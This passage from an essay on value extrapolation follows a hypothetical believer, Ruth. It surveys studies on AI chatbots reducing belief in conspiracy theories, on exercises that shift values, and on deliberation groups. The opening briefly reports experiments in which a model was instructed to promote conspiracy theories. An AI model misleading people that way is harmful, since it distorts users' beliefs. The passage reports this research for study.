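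But telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. This reversal resembles the milder version of the two-argument model, in which Ruth's starting point stops mattering once she has reconsidered often enough. To confirm it, researchers would also need to give another group the accurate case first and the misleading one second, then check whether both groups end up with the same beliefs.

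### Whether attitudes follow the belief

Nearly all of these experiments measured belief in a theory, which reveals little about values. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues also asked how favourably participants saw Jews. Their 1,224 participants each endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. Some talked with an AI model that argued against the theory, some talked with the model about working from home, and some only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

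Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 13 points compared with the unrelated conversation, but average favourability towards Jews hardly changed. Among the 266 participants who had started out unfavourable, it rose by 7 points on the same comparison. Their hostility seems to have rested partly on what they thought Jews had done, so it weakened when they came to doubt this. Simply stating that the belief was dangerous had much less effect, which makes it unlikely that people were just giving the answers the researchers wanted.

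It is less clear how long the change in attitude lasted. Rabb and colleagues used each person's immediate change to predict their later one, and estimate that about half the effect on both belief and favourability remained after a month. A simpler comparison of the groups still found a difference in belief at that point, but no significant difference in favourability among people who had started out hostile. The conversations also changed beliefs less among the most conspiratorial and hostile participants, who probably come closest to having a worldview at stake.

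Favourability towards a group isn't a Schwartz value either. Someone could come to like Jews more because they had stopped believing a slander about them, and still care as much about fairness and security as before. If Ruth stopped believing that unbelievers are wicked, she might become warmer towards her atheist colleague while keeping all her terminal values.

A change in one belief may also not spread far to others. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a meta-analysis in which debunking worked better when the arguments addressed the specific beliefs that researchers then measured. Some spreading does occur, since belief in unrelated conspiracies also fell in the 2024 experiments. Neither result is a good guide to how far the effects of losing belief in God would spread, because few people connect the moon landing to much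 else, whereas a believer may have connected God to marriage, work and death.

### Changing a value directly

Values can also change without anyone correcting a belief. In 2014, Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv published three experiments with 142 students in the United States and Israel. Some students spent half an hour on exercises about the importance of helping others, which included persuading themselves that it matters. The rest did similar exercises about how flexible personality is. The first group came to rate benevolence as more important, and in one experiment they also became more willing to volunteer. In another, the higher ratings lasted at least four weeks.

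The samples were small, and the students could probably tell which value the exercises favoured, so some may have raised their ratings to agree with the researchers. Four weeks is also short compared with the years that panel studies cover. But if the effect is real, reflection may change a person's values as well as uncover them. Whether Ruth became kinder or more independent might depend on which of the two she spent a year thinking about, even if she had the same facts either way. A helper who simulated her reflection would therefore have to choose what she thought about.

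### The same information in different company

Researchers can also give people the same information and vary whom they discuss it with. The political scientists Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä did this in a Finnish experiment on immigration, published in 2015. They sorted participants by their views, then randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed discussion groups. All the groups received background information and had a moderator.

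People who opposed immigration became more favourable to it after discussing it, even when they talked only with other opponents. At least on this question, the make-up of the group did not change the direction in which their views moved.

In an earlier Colorado experiment by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups with people from their own city. The views of the Boulder and Colorado Springs groups moved further apart. The groups had no moderator or balanced background information, which may explain why the result differed from Finland's, though the topics and countries differed too.

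If those conditions do explain it, a helper could make Ruth's extrapolation depend less on whom she talks to by imagining well-run discussions instead of ordinary ones. Someone would still have to decide what counts as balanced information about God, which is harder than compiling a fact sheet on immigration. The extrapolation would also be less like what would really happen to her, since her conversations with her sister and her colleague are unlikely to have a moderator.

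### From single judgements to a worldview

These effects might scale up because people lose a worldview through many smaller judgements, each of which can affect the next. If Ruth judges her pastor harshly because she has just read about a scandal, she may stop asking his advice, and then judge the next question without him. In the 2012 result on the doctrine of double effect, the gap between philosophers grew from 16 points to 42 when two pairs of cases influenced them in the same direction, which suggests that such effects can accumulate. However, the basic effect on the doctrine did not replicate, so this is weak evidence.

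However, small effects may cancel out. Suppose Ruth makes a hundred judgements while losing her faith, and the circumstances of each one nudge her a point towards her old community or away from it. If the direction of each nudge is independent of the others, she will typically end up about 10 points (the square root of 100) from where she would otherwise have been, compared with 100 points if they all go the same way. The order in which she reads things probably produces mostly independent nudges. New friends are more likely to keep nudging her in the same direction, so they may matter much more than the order of her reading.

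People also have more reason to think carefully about their own marriage than about a boxcar. Ruth would return to the question over several years, hear the arguments many times and see some of the consequences. Most participants in these experiments answered once, within minutes, about something that didn't affect them. An effect that persists after a minute and a half of reflection might disappear after years of thought and experience like Ruth's.

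But path dependence could be much stronger in ordinary life than in these experiments. Participants usually had to read both cases or listen to the correction, whereas Ruth can decide whom to talk to next. If her sister speaks first and persuades her that the colleague enjoys talking people out of churches, Ruth may never talk to the colleague. The order of the conversations could then determine which arguments she hears.

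Researchers could test this on people who already have doubts about their religion. They could randomly assign which of two speakers each person hears first, then require half of the people to hear the other speaker and let the rest choose whether to. They could measure everyone's values for several years. If the order mattered only among people who were free to skip the second speaker, a helper could remove much of the path dependence by making sure the idealised Ruth heard both. If it also mattered among people who had to hear both, the helper would have to decide who should speak first.
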